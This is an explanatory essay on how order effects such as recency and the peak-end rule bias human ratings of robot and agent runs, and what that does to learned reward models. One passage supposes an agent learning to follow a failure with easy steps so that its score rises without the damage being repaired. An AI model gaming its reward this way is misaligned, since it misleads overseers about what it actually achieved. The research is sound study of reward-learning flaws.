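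Checklists for agents contain many questions about faults, such as whether the agent deleted anything, repeated itself or made a false claim, so they are the kind most likely to inflate the overall rating of a flawed run. If the result carries over, good runs would keep their ratings and flawed runs would get higher ones, so a reward model trained on the overall ratings would learn too small a difference between them. The final experiment in the series found that rating specific aspects also made people's overall ratings less predictive.

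Labelers may feel less inclined to be generous than restaurant customers, because they are paid to find faults and their ratings do not hurt a waiter. They could still feel that reporting the same fault twice is redundant. Putting the overall question first does not reliably solve this, because the consumer surveys already listed it first and people could see the other questions below it. Showing the overall question on a separate first screen would help only until a labeler learned that the checklist always follows.

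Calculating the score from the checklist answers avoids the problem, since there is no overall rating to inflate. Labelers can still leave comments, which help find faults the checklist missed. If a project also needs a human verdict, it can collect that from a different group. As with interim ratings, it should not simply pool overall ratings collected with and without the extra questions.

### Training and experience

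Recency persisted after training in the 1993 experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*. The training aimed to help participants understand the task as fully as possible and assess each piece of evidence. Telling people how to evaluate each item apparently does not teach them to combine the items evenly, so training labelers may not be enough, even though it seems simpler than changing the protocol.

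When the same participants in these experiments judged several kinds of evidence, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how much two items differed in value, whether or not they pointed in the same direction. This conflicts with the adding version of the belief-adjustment model, in which order matters only for mixed evidence. A project that applies a remedy only to runs with obvious errors could therefore miss some biased labels.

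Studies disagree on whether professional experience reduces recency effects. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that audit experience reduced recency. In *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996) gave auditors two good and two bad pieces of evidence in opposite orders and asked for a revised opinion after each piece. Experienced auditors showed no less recency than their less experienced colleagues. Hiring experts may still improve labels because they recognize more errors, but a project cannot assume that they will weigh early and late errors evenly. A project could test this by showing a few episodes to separate groups of experts, forward to one group and in reverse to the other.

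## Tests with people judging robots and simulated agents

In the experiment described in the first section, Luebbers and colleagues had people watch videos of a robot, rate each part on its own, and then judge the whole separately. The laboratory experiments on ability and evidence never did this. The robot experiment is the closest test so far of any of the five remedies on judgments of agent behavior.

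### Six videos of a robot arm

The robot, a manufacturing arm called Sawyer, had to pick up parts for a small flat-pack table and deliver them to a person assembling it. It delivered every part in two videos, only some parts in two others, and none in the remaining two. The team recruited 54 people online and randomly assigned each to one of three orders: failures first and successes last, successes first and failures last, or successes at both ends and failures in the middle. One person failed the attention checks, which left 53.

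After each video, participants answered a comprehension question and rated from 1 to 7 how competently the robot had performed in that video. After the sixth video, they played a short memory-matching game before taking the final survey. The survey asked how competent the robot had been at its tasks overall and included longer sets of questions about competence and trust.

| Order | Average of the six video ratings | Recalled overall rating | Competence scale | Trust scale |
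|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures first | 3.46 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 3.68 |
| Failures in the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 3.65 |
| Failures last | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

The average video ratings differed by at most 0.27 points between orders, which was not statistically significant. The recalled ratings differed by up to 1.38 points, although the same people had rated every video only minutes earlier. A project that used the final, recalled rating as its label would have kept a strong recency effect, which averaging the video ratings would have largely avoided.

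Rating each part therefore did not give people a balanced overall impression, and only averaging those ratings helped. In contrast, Hands and Avons found that rating television pictures continuously removed recency from the final rating. The memory game may explain some of the difference, because it gave participants time to forget their earlier answers. A verdict given right after the last segment might be closer to the segment ratings.

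The recalled rating was 1.43 points below the average of the same people's video ratings when the failures came last, but it matched that average almost exactly when the successes came last. Giving more weight to late videos does not explain this difference well on its own, because a strong ending should then have raised the recalled rating about as much as a weak ending lowered it. People may punish late failures more than they reward late successes, or final ratings may be lower in general, with a good ending making up the difference.

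Luebbers and colleagues cite a study of imaginary hotel stays that found a similar asymmetry. Bad experiences counted more when they came late, and good ones counted more when they came early. A position weight in a preference model could not reproduce this pattern because it multiplies good and bad steps alike.

Each group had about 18 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Based on the reported statistics, the true gap in recalled ratings between failures first and failures last could be from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. The experiment could also have missed a small order effect in the average video ratings.

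A more serious gap is that everyone rated every video, and no comparison group gave only a final rating. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the video ratings weakened or strengthened the recency effect. The finding that averaging removes the effect does not need such a group, because it compares two measures from the same people.

The videos were also easier to rate separately than the segments of an agent episode. Each showed a complete delivery, and anyone could see whether the parts had arrived. Unlike the empty backup in the section on theory, no video changed the meaning of an earlier one. Averaging worked under these favorable conditions, but a test with errors that span several segments could turn out differently.

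The team considers the averaged ratings more accurate because the robot did the same work in every condition. That is right for ratings of how competent the robot had been, but less clearly so for ratings of trust. Trust is partly a prediction, so late failures may deserve extra weight.

Luebbers and colleagues recommend that researchers running robot studies take ratings at intervals and average them, though they warn that frequent surveys can bore or tire participants. They also suggest leaving longer gaps between major events and continuing an interaction past a failure so that it does not end on one. They propose that robots could also continue past a failure to protect people's opinion of them, or end on one to lower trust that is too high.

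An agent trained on labels with a recency bias might also learn, without anyone intending it, to follow a failure with a few easy steps. Completing them would raise its score without repairing the damage.

### Trust measured while the robot works

Researchers had suspected for some time that ratings taken after a run miss part of what people thought during it. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose reliability dropped at different times in different runs, and counterbalanced the runs. The drops affected trust and how often people switched the robot's autonomy on or off. According to Luebbers and colleagues, people were slightly more likely to change modes when the drop came midway or late in a run, but the evidence was statistically weak.

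Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) argued in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* that measuring trust only after a run hides how it changes and makes the measure prone to primacy and recency effects. They therefore also asked about trust at regular intervals during the run. Trust fell steeply after the robot became less reliable and recovered slowly while it performed well.

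These answers are running overall ratings that fall quickly and recover slowly, which can produce an order effect even if people forget nothing. Suppose trust starts at its maximum of 5, drops by 2 after a failure and regains 0.5 after each success. A robot attempts ten tasks and fails one. The last rating is 5 if it fails the second task, because trust has fully recovered after the sixth, but 3 if it fails the tenth.

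Averaging all ten ratings overcorrects, as in the section on theory, giving 4.5 for the early failure and 4.8 for the late one. Neither summary gives the two robots the same score. The video ratings in the Sawyer experiment avoid this problem because each covers only the latest video.

Another option is to let people decide when to rate. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), participants directed a robot arm that sorted cargo aboard a simulated space station and could move a trust slider whenever they liked. This avoids interruptions, but if the slider stayed still for five minutes, a labeling project would have to guess whether the participant's trust was steady or they had forgotten about the slider.

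### Marking progress and mistakes

The largest collection of human feedback from within episodes comes from DeepMind. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that moved, handled objects and answered questions in a simulated house. In five-minute sessions, a human player gave it instructions, such as to put a roll of tissue on the bathtub. The agent had first learned by imitating recordings of people doing such tasks.

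Other people then watched recordings of these sessions and marked individual moments as good or bad. They placed a positive mark where the agent completed an instruction or made progress toward it, and a negative mark where it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For example, picking up the right object earned a positive mark, and dropping it on the floor earned a negative one. Raters could move back and forth through the video. They averaged 14 marks per episode, or one every 21 seconds, and the team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

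The team chose marks because the sessions differed too much in room layout, conversation and tasks to be compared as wholes. Their preference model, which they call inter-temporal Bradley-Terry, instead compares two moments of the same episode.

The model gives each moment a utility U, which depends on everything the agent has seen and heard up to then. For an earlier moment with utility U₁ and a later one with utility U₂, the training loss depends on the marks between them:

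- Only positive marks: −ln σ(U₂ − U₁)
- Only negative marks: −ln σ(U₁ − U₂)
- No marks: C × (U₂ − U₁)²

σ is the logistic function from the first section, and C is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps utility steady when nothing notable happens. The algorithm skips pairs with both positive and negative marks between them. If utility rises by 1 across a positive mark, the loss is 0.31, and if it falls by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore pushes utility up across positive marks and down across negative ones.

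The reward for a step is the change in utility during that step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final utility minus the starting utility.

Training on this reward improved the agent. In live five-minute sessions, people judged 89% of its interactions successful. This was 93% of the rate for humans in the same role and significantly better than the rate for the agent trained by imitation alone. In an automatic test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the imitation-only agent. It also did better on a set of 162 difficult situations taken from recordings, even compared with an imitation-only agent that had more than twice as many parameters.

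The team also used the marks another way, training a second reward model to predict, at each moment, whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none. Agents trained with this model improved on imitation but did significantly worse than those trained with the comparison model.

These results show that the marks were informative, but the team did not test them for order effects or collect overall judgments of the same episodes for comparison. Marking should in principle resist recency effects, since each mark refers to one moment and raters don't have to sum up five minutes in a single answer. Raters could still mark more carefully towards the end of an episode, or mark an early action as a mistake only because they had already seen what it led to.

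The loss function also weights marks unevenly. In the published algorithm, every pair of moments in an episode contributes to the loss, so a mark has more influence when it separates more pairs. In an episode with 100 moments and a single mark, a mark halfway through separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, while a mark after the 95th moment separates only 95 × 5 = 475. This should matter little for events that can happen at any time, such as picking up an object, but it could matter for steps that agents nearly always take last, such as saving a file.

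Abramson and colleagues also point out that people find it easier to judge what is happening now than its later consequences, and that the method treats every mark as equally important. An agent might therefore avoid a step that raters often mark as a setback, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For a computer-use agent, the method would also give a deleted folder the same weight as a misplaced click.

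Hidden errors are also a problem. A rater who scrolls back can mark the step that caused a failure as negative. But the utility of that step depends only on what the agent had observed by then, and if nothing on the screen looked wrong, the model can learn little from the mark.

### Short clips and whole episodes

Since Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of one to two seconds, most reward learning for simulated agents has used short clips instead of whole episodes. Order can hardly bias judgments of such short clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the drawbacks of both short clips and whole episodes.

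Clips make it easier than whole episodes do to work out which steps deserve credit. A preference between two 300-step episodes shows which episode is better but not which of the 600 steps made it so. The team used whole episodes in its own experiments, in tasks of 100 to 5,760 steps, and suspects that the difficulty of assigning credit caused some of the noise in its results.

Short clips reduce one bias towards endings but allow another, because people also judge how good the agent's position is at the end of the clip, as in Knox and colleagues' example of the car about to hit a wall. The standard formula doesn't account for this judgment, so the fitting algorithm attributes the labeler's guess about the future to the steps in the clip.

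Comparing whole episodes that start and finish in the same state avoids this guess, because the position then has the same value for both. The 2025 team chose whole episodes for this reason. But it simulated the preferences, so its experiments did not test how well people judge 5,760 steps.

The loss of context is worse for computer-use agents than for Atari games. A viewer can tell from two seconds of a racing game whether the car is on the road, but a desktop recording of that length may show one click on a button marked "Continue", and whether that click was right could depend on a form the agent filled in a minute earlier.

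Bewley and Lecue (2022) found in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* that comparing whole episodes has its own problems. Their reward functions are decision trees, so a reader can see which situations earn a reward. They collected 62 people's preferences between recorded episodes of four simulated tasks, and their fitting algorithm divided credit equally among the steps of each episode.

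In one task, an agent had to cross a maze to reach food. In most of the recorded episodes where the agent reached the upper third of the maze, it went on to reach the food, so the algorithm rewarded the entire upper third. An agent trained on this reward learned to solve most of the maze but had no incentive to continue to the food.

When a program that knew the true score labeled pairs from the same recordings, the trained agent did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. So equal credit was not the whole problem, and something in the human preferences must have contributed. People may have overlooked differences that the program counted, or they may have weighted parts of the episodes unevenly, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

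### Videos that loop

Bewley and Lecue designed their labeling screen with the peak-end rule in mind. The two videos played side by side and looped until the participant answered, with no time limit. They hoped that seeing every part many times would partly offset the extra weight people give the ending, but they did not compare looping videos with videos that played once.

The arithmetic of rotation in the theory section suggests that looping a video could help if labelers answer at random points. Every step is then equally likely to be the last one seen before answering, so the recency effect averages out across many labels. If labelers usually answer when the video reaches its end, looping changes little. A project could check by recording when each labeler answers, without giving labelers extra work.

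Looping doesn't reduce the peak's influence under the peak-end rule, because the most intense moment remains the most intense however often people see it. Repetition might even make that moment more memorable.

Replaying clips is also practical only for short videos. Bewley and Lecue estimate that 600 to 620 comparisons took about an hour of human time, or roughly six seconds each. That is enough time to watch a two-second clip three times, but not to finish a ten-second clip once. Labelers are unlikely to watch a 20-minute desktop recording several times before answering, though they might replay a few decisive segments.

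They also distinguish videos from static displays such as line plots. A video unfolds in time, like the experiences the peak-end rule describes, while a plot shows the whole episode at once. For a computer-use agent, the equivalent of a plot might be a page of small screenshots or a list of every file the agent changed. Labelers could start anywhere, but those who read from top to bottom would still see the steps in order.

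### Reasons for a preference

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons between pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot driving towards a goal past obstacles. For each pair, the labeler chose the better clip and used a checklist to mark the reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoother movement.

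Their reward model learns to predict both the choice and the reasons. The training loss is the usual error in the predicted preference plus 0.2 times the error in the predicted reasons. Some versions also include a smoothing penalty on rewards that are very large or change abruptly between steps. The team trained driving agents on the ordinary task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned human reward. Three annotators then chose between the agents' runs without knowing which agent produced which run.

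| Reward model trained with | Success rate (0.1 / 0.2) | Annotators' approval (0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Preferences and smoothing | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| Preferences, reasons and smoothing | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Adding reasons to preferences improved all four figures. But smoothing alone did at least as well as reasons alone, and it required no extra work from labelers. With smoothing in place, adding reasons raised the success rate at one setting, lowered it at the other, and barely changed approval. With so few comparisons and annotators, differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence. The reasons may have helped mainly by keeping the model from overfitting 350 choices, which smoothing can also do.

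These results don't show whether giving reasons changes an order effect. All four reward models learned from the same choices, and labelers ticked reasons for every choice, so comparing the models shows only how much the reasons help the algorithm. Having to give a reason might make a labeler go back to the middle of a clip to check how close the robot came to a rock. Or the labeler might choose based on the ending and then tick whatever reasons fit. Testing how the question affects labelers would require a second group that made the same comparisons without giving reasons.

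When Nayak and colleagues add up the rewards in a clip, they multiply the reward of each successive step by a further 0.9, so the 23rd step counts less than a tenth as much as the first. If labelers gave extra weight to endings, this formula would fit their judgments poorly because it gives more weight to early steps.

### Teaching labelers and rewording the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people form preferences. Most work on the mismatch between people and preference models changes the model instead. Participants compared pairs of short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. They first learned that the vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

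The researchers wanted people to judge a path by either the plain sum of rewards along it or its regret, which measures how far the path falls short of the best possible decisions.

Suppose two three-move paths start four moves from the destination. The first picks up a coin but ends five moves away, while the second picks up nothing and ends one move away. The sums are −2 and −3, so the first path ranks higher by the plain sum. The best continuation is worth 45 points after the first path and 49 after the second, for totals of 43 and 46. The first path therefore has a regret of 3 and the second has none. By the usual logistic formula, people who follow the plain sum would choose the first path 73% of the time, and people who follow regret would choose the second 95% of the time.

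The rules differ in whether a path's end position counts. The team tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. For each, they measured how well that rule predicted people's choices, compared with how well it predicted the choices of a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards the plain sum | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each path's sum or regret | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
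| Teach the rule, then label the same task | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach the rule, then label a new task | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift | Small, not significant |

The first intervention is only a proof of concept, because a project that could display the true reward would not need labels. Teaching participants is more practical. They learned to calculate the sum or the regret, practiced with feedback and then labeled 50 pairs. Those who learned regret did not carry it over to a new game about a spaceship, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned the sum. The team suspects that calculating regret tired them out.

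Teaching worked here, although training did not remove recency in the 1993 experiments on belief updating. The participants here learned a specific rule for combining the parts of a path, which may be more useful to teach. This is also much easier on a grid, where every move has a known point value, than in labeling work, where nobody can tell a labeler how many points a badly named file is worth.

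Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people slightly towards the plain sum. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because people's unprompted choices were already close to the regret rule. In a follow-up with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly shifted people towards regret instead. A project should therefore test a new wording on a small sample before relying on it.

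Better agreement with a rule did not always produce a better reward function. After people learned the plain sum and labeled the same task, their choices fitted the rule closely, but the reward functions an algorithm learned from them performed comparatively poorly. The team attributes this to the plain sum, which can leave the underlying rewards ambiguous even when the choices follow it.

None of the interventions targeted order effects, but they are relevant to how much weight labelers should give a run's ending. A labeler asked only "Which run is better?" has to decide whether a good final state makes up for careless work along the way. With separate questions about the final state and the agent's decisions, labelers would not each have to make that choice. If they still gave the ending extra weight when judging the decisions, that would be easier to recognize as a bias.

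Researchers could also use the preference data that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues released to test directly for recency effects. Because the true reward of every move on the grid is known, they could estimate whether a coin near the end of a path swayed people more than the same coin near the beginning, after controlling for where each path ended. Comparing that estimate between the control group and the other groups would show whether teaching or rewording reduces the effect, without collecting new labels.

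## Preference models that weight timesteps by position

If a coin near the end of a path sways labelers more than the same coin near the start, a project can correct for this after it has collected the labels, by giving each step's reward a position weight in the preference model:

R(A) = w₁r(a₁) + w₂r(a₂) + … + wₙr(aₙ)

The standard formula gives every timestep a weight of 1. In a position-weighted model, an algorithm fits the weights and the rewards together so that the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. If this works, the weights reflect the labelers' habits and the rewards reflect the agent's behavior. Developers then drop the weights and train the agent on the rewards.

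*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a biased labeler with a single number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so a project does not have to estimate n separate weights. Step t of n has weight γ^(n−t), which gives the last step weight 1, the step before it γ, and the one before that γ². A small γ describes someone who judges a clip almost entirely by its ending, and γ = 1 weights every step equally, as in the standard formula.

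### How the weights change what a model learns

Suppose γ is 0.5, so the steps of a three-step clip have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. In one clip, an agent fixes two small bugs, worth 3 points each, and then scrolls idly, which is worth nothing. In another, it scrolls twice and then fixes a larger bug worth 4 points.

| Clip | Rewards | Plain sum | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small fixes, then scrolling | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 0.75 + 1.5 + 0 = 2.25 |
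| Scrolling, then one large fix | 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 |

The first clip is better by 2 points, and a labeler who counted every step equally would choose it 88% of the time. The biased labeler sees the second clip as better by 1.75 points and chooses it 85% of the time.

An equal-weight model can reproduce those choices only if a large fix is worth 1.75 points more than two small ones. If other labels show that a small fix is worth 3 points, the model's estimate for the large one is 7.75. An agent trained on that reward would leave two small bugs alone to fix one large one. In a model with the right weights, the two small fixes count for 2.25 points instead of 6, so adding 1.75 gives the large fix its true value of 4.

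Applying the weights to a labeler without that bias does about as much damage. The table shows each model's inferred value for the large fix.

| | Labeler counts steps equally | Labeler has γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with equal weights | 4 | 7.75 |
| Model with γ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |

A project that guesses γ instead of estimating it could therefore end up with worse rewards than one that ignores order effects altogether.

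### Simulated short-sighted labelers

B-Pref is a benchmark for algorithms that learn rewards from preferences. In place of a human labeler, a program chooses between clips using a known reward, which researchers also use to evaluate the trained agent. Some versions of the program imitate human failings. One of them, Myopic, always picks the clip with the higher weighted total reward, where later timesteps count more (γ = 0.9). Lee and colleagues reason that people may remember and focus on the end of a clip they have just watched, but they assumed the value of 0.9 rather than estimating it from human labels.

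B-Pref's short-sighted labeler is strongly biased toward late steps. In the 50-step clips used for walking robots, the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight. The benchmark's two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, weight all steps equally and have no information about the labeler's habits. Lee and colleagues attribute poor performance mainly to random errors, not short-sightedness. They suggest that future algorithms could learn more efficiently by approximating the labeler's irrationality, as fitted position weights would.

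In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested three algorithms with the Myopic program and with an unbiased one that always picks the clip with the higher unweighted sum of rewards. MRN extends PEBBLE, and RIME is the team's own method. Each cell below gives the agent's score after training on unbiased labels, then its score after training on Myopic labels.

| Task | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
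| Two-legged walking (points) | 877 / 763 | 914 / 882 | 959 / 952 |
| Four-legged walking (points) | 620 / 623 | 683 / 526 | 678 / 688 |
| Pressing a button (success) | 100% / 99.8% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Hammering (success) | 37% / 48% | 67% / 42% | 56% / 71% |

The Myopic labels did surprisingly little harm. Some scores fell and others rose, and with only five runs per cell, most of the differences could be due to chance. For example, PEBBLE lost 115 points on two-legged walking, but its five scores with Myopic labels had a standard deviation of 166. Only RIME's loss of 7 points on the same task, less than 1%, clearly exceeds the variation between runs. Random errors did much more harm. When the program reversed 30% of its choices, PEBBLE scored 431 points on two-legged walking and pressed the button successfully only 22% of the time.

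This is probably because these clips start and stop at arbitrary points in the agent's movement. A good stride is about as likely to fall at the start of a clip as at the end, so over many clips every kind of step gets roughly the same average weight. An equal-weight model then learns approximately the right rewards, but on a smaller scale. In recordings of whole computer tasks, the weights don't even out this way because the agent nearly always reads the instruction first and reports success last, so the mild results with walking robots may not carry over.

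RIME filters labels by their probability under its reward model instead of estimating position weights. It discards improbable labels and reverses those with a probability below 1 in 1,000. This helps against scattered mistakes but should be a weak defense against recency bias, because a reward model trained on labels that share a bias can learn to assign them a high probability.

Cheng and colleagues also collected 100 preferences from five students with no robotics background who were training a simulated robot to do backflips. The students' choices disagreed with an expert-designed reward almost 40% of the time. It is unclear from that rate alone whether the students favored the ends of clips or had trouble judging backflips. The team calls for simulated labelers that make more human-like errors.

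### Weights estimated from human ratings

The decaying weight in Hamberg and de Ridder's video-quality study has the same shape as B-Pref's, but they fitted it to real people's judgments. Their viewers' continuous ratings separately measured how good each moment looked, so they had to estimate only the weights, whereas in ordinary reward learning the rewards are unknown too.

A labeling project could copy this design on a small sample. One group of labelers would rate each segment, and another would give only a final rating of the whole episode. The groups are separate because rating the segments can change a person's final rating. A regression of the final ratings on the segment ratings would then estimate one weight per segment, which the project could apply to its main set of labels. The design still depends on the segment ratings being free of order effects, and it would not correctly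 account for errors whose importance becomes clear only later.

### Weights that depend on what happens

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) computes the weights from the content of the clip. Its reward model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The model takes a clip of 100 steps and gives each step a reward and a weight. The reward depends on everything up to that step, while the weight depends on the whole clip. The weights in a clip sum to 1. The preference formula uses the weighted sum of the rewards, but the agent trains on the unweighted rewards.

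The procedure matches the remedy described above, but the weights represent each timestep's importance rather than its position. In a successful run by a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the weight jumped when the robot turned towards the goal. In a failed run, the weight jumped when the robot flipped over. Kim and colleagues designed the model with people's sensitivity to remarkable moments in mind, so the weights relate more to the peak in the peak-end rule than to the end.

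The researchers provided the human labels themselves, comparing 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips per task. They also trained the models on labels from a program that adds up the true rewards with equal weights. The table shows average scores for Preference Transformer and for a standard model, which judges each step by itself and weights all steps equally.

| Tasks | Labels from | Standard model | Preference Transformer |
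|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze | People | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Crossing a maze | Program | 26.3 | 50.0 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Hopping and walking | Program | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Moving objects with an arm | People | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| Moving objects with an arm | Program | 77.3 | 77.6 |

In the maze, Preference Transformer gained nearly as much with labels from the program, which has no order effects, as with human labels. Correcting a human bias therefore cannot be the main reason for its advantage there. It probably benefits from taking earlier steps into account when it assigns a reward.

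In hopping and walking, the model had a large advantage only with human labels. This could be because people weighted the steps unevenly, or because they considered context that a step-by-step reward misses, such as whether the robot was about to fall. A third model, which remembers earlier steps but weights all rewards equally, scored 71.0 with human labels, so memory alone may explain about two-fifths of the gain. The weights might explain some of the rest, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

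Dropping importance weights is riskier than dropping position weights. Suppose the model gives a flip a reward of −1 and a weight of 0.5, while ordinary steps have weights of about 0.005. In the preference formula, the flip counts 100 times as much as an ordinary step with the same reward. The agent trains without the weights, so it receives only the −1. If the labelers were right to care so much about the flip, most of the information about its importance is lost.

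Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, keep the standard preference formula but use importance differently. They train a second network to predict what happens after a clip. That network's attention weights determine how much each earlier step contributes to the prediction. Verma and Metcalf treat these weights as a stand-in for human attention, on the theory that people judging a clip attend to the steps that best summarize it.

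The training procedure then pushes the reward for each step towards a share of the clip's total that matches the step's share of the attention. If the reward model currently gives a clip 10 points and a step has 20% of the attention, the target for that step is 2 points. This procedure raised PEBBLE's average score from 0.56 to 0.66 on robot-arm tasks and from 0.48 to 0.59 on movement tasks, where a score of 1 means matching an agent trained on the true reward. Splitting the total equally among the steps worked less well.

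A program supplied all of these labels too, and it counted every step equally. The improvement therefore shows that the method helps assign credit, not that it corrects an order effect. With biased human labels, the method could make an order effect worse. The most recent steps are often the best guide to what happens next, so the network may give the most weight to the end of a clip, where a labeler with a recency bias has already given too much credit. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that what the network weights heavily may not matter to a particular person.

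### Corrections while a robot works

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, applied the peak-end rule to the moment when a person interrupts a robot to correct it. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

In the peak-and-drop model, a person's opinion of the robot rises to a peak and then falls until the person steps in. The model therefore ranks each moment above the previous one before the peak, and below the previous one after it. Nobody records when the peak occurred, so the fitting algorithm alternates between estimating the peak's position and refitting the value of each moment. A simpler model assumes that the person's opinion falls the whole time before the interruption.

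The simpler model predicted the time until the interruption with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 for peak-and-drop, and was also better at inferring where the person wanted the object to go. This is evidence against one use of the peak-end rule. It hardly tests the rule itself, because the rule concerns judgments of a finished experience, and people who interrupt a robot are reacting to what it is doing at the time.

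Wang also tried giving older moments less weight when predicting interruptions, using a decay factor like B-Pref's γ. This made the predictions worse. For the simpler model, the average error rose from 1.18 seconds with equal weights to 1.49 seconds with a factor of 0.7. Recent moments alone were apparently not the best predictor of when a person would step in. However, these weights apply to the history used in the forecast and don't model the person's memory. The preference formula has no position weights, and Wang did not train a robot on the learned values.

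### Telling weights and rewards apart

A step affects the labels only through the product of its weight and its reward. If an event always occurs at the same position, its weight and reward cannot be estimated separately, however many labels of the same kind are collected. Suppose every agent ends with a summary. A model that gives the summary a reward of 1 and a weight of 2 predicts the same choices as a model that gives it a reward of 2 and a weight of 1. After the weights are dropped, however, the first model assigns summaries half as much reward as the second.

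Moving an event to a different position helps determine what events are worth. In the bug-fixing example, suppose the project knows that γ is 0.5 but not the value of either kind of fix. The first comparison shows that the value of a large fix is 1.75 points more than 0.75 times the value of a small fix. Values of 3 for a small fix and 4 for a large one satisfy this, but so do 1 and 2.5. The project then shows the same labeler a clip in which the large fix comes first. This clip's weighted total is 1, against 2.25 for the clip with two small fixes, so the labeler chooses it only 22% of the time. Only the values 3 and 4 fit both results.

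An equal-weight model cannot use this difference, because it gives the clip the same total wherever the large fix comes. Its best prediction is the average of 85% and 22%, or 54%, which implies that one large fix is worth slightly more than two small ones. This estimate is better than the first but still wrong. If γ is also unknown, the project needs at least one more comparison that places the fixes differently.

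Agents often fix bugs, open files and run tests at many different points in a task, so the positions of these steps already vary somewhat. Cutting clips at random points adds more variation. Neither helps with the final summary, because it comes last in every forward clip that contains it. Counterbalancing the viewing direction, so that some clips play in reverse, can put the summary first, but the fitted weights then describe when labelers saw a step rather than when it happened.

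Another solution is to assume that the weights follow a smooth curve. One can then estimate γ from the steps that occur in many positions and use the curve to calculate the weight of the last step. This works only if the last step follows the same pattern as the others. If people pay extra attention to a closing message, the curve will underestimate its weight, and the reward model will again overvalue summaries.

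The scale of the weights is arbitrary, because doubling every weight and halving every reward leaves all predictions unchanged. Setting the last weight to 1, as B-Pref does, fixes the scale without changing which behavior the reward model ranks highest.

Preference labels can fail to identify the reward function even when every weight is 1. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels generated by it would always be enough to find a reward function with the same best behavior as the true one. They proved that the model that simply sums rewards is not generally identifiable. For instance, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can reverse what the agent should do. An agent that loses 1 point per step should finish quickly, but if 2 points are added to every reward, it gains 1 point per step and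 should never finish.

Position weights do not solve this problem, and comparing runs of different lengths may not either. With a γ of 0.9, the weights add up to 9.95 over 50 steps and 10.0 over 300. If every wasted step subtracts 0.1 points, the plain sums of two such runs differ by 25 points, but their weighted totals differ by only 0.005. A labeler with this bias would be almost indifferent between them, so the labels would contain hardly any information about wasted steps, even for a model with exactly the right weights.

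Knox and colleagues also proved that preferences between single steps are not enough to infer how much a person discounts over time. They are not enough to infer B-Pref's γ either, because the last step of a clip always has weight 1 and a one-step clip has no other steps. A project that collects its preferences on single steps therefore has to estimate position weights from other data.

### When the end deserves its weight

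A large weight on late timesteps may reflect good judgment. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Even among pairs with the same difference in the plain sum of rewards, people tended to prefer the path that had improved the vehicle's position more. The regret model, which accounts for this improvement, predicted the choices with an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the plain sum and 0.69 for random guessing.

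A position-weighted model could treat the value a labeler places on the state a step leaves behind as a recency effect. Suppose saving a file earns 1 point in itself and leaves the computer in a state worth 2 more points to the user. A labeler who considers both gives the step 3 points. If agents always save at the end, the model can fit this score with a reward of 1 and a weight of 3. Dropping the weight would then discard the 2 points for having a saved file, which may be what the user cared about most.

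The regret model suggests a way to distinguish the two explanations. For tasks without chance events, it takes the plain sum and adds the value of the final state minus the value of the starting state. That difference equals the sum of the changes in value at each step, so lasting improvement or damage counts in full wherever it occurs. If two agents act identically except that one deletes an unrelated photograph at step 3 and the other deletes it at step 97, they leave the computer in the same state, and a labeler who cares about the final state should penalize both equally. A larger penalty for the late deletion would point to an order effect.

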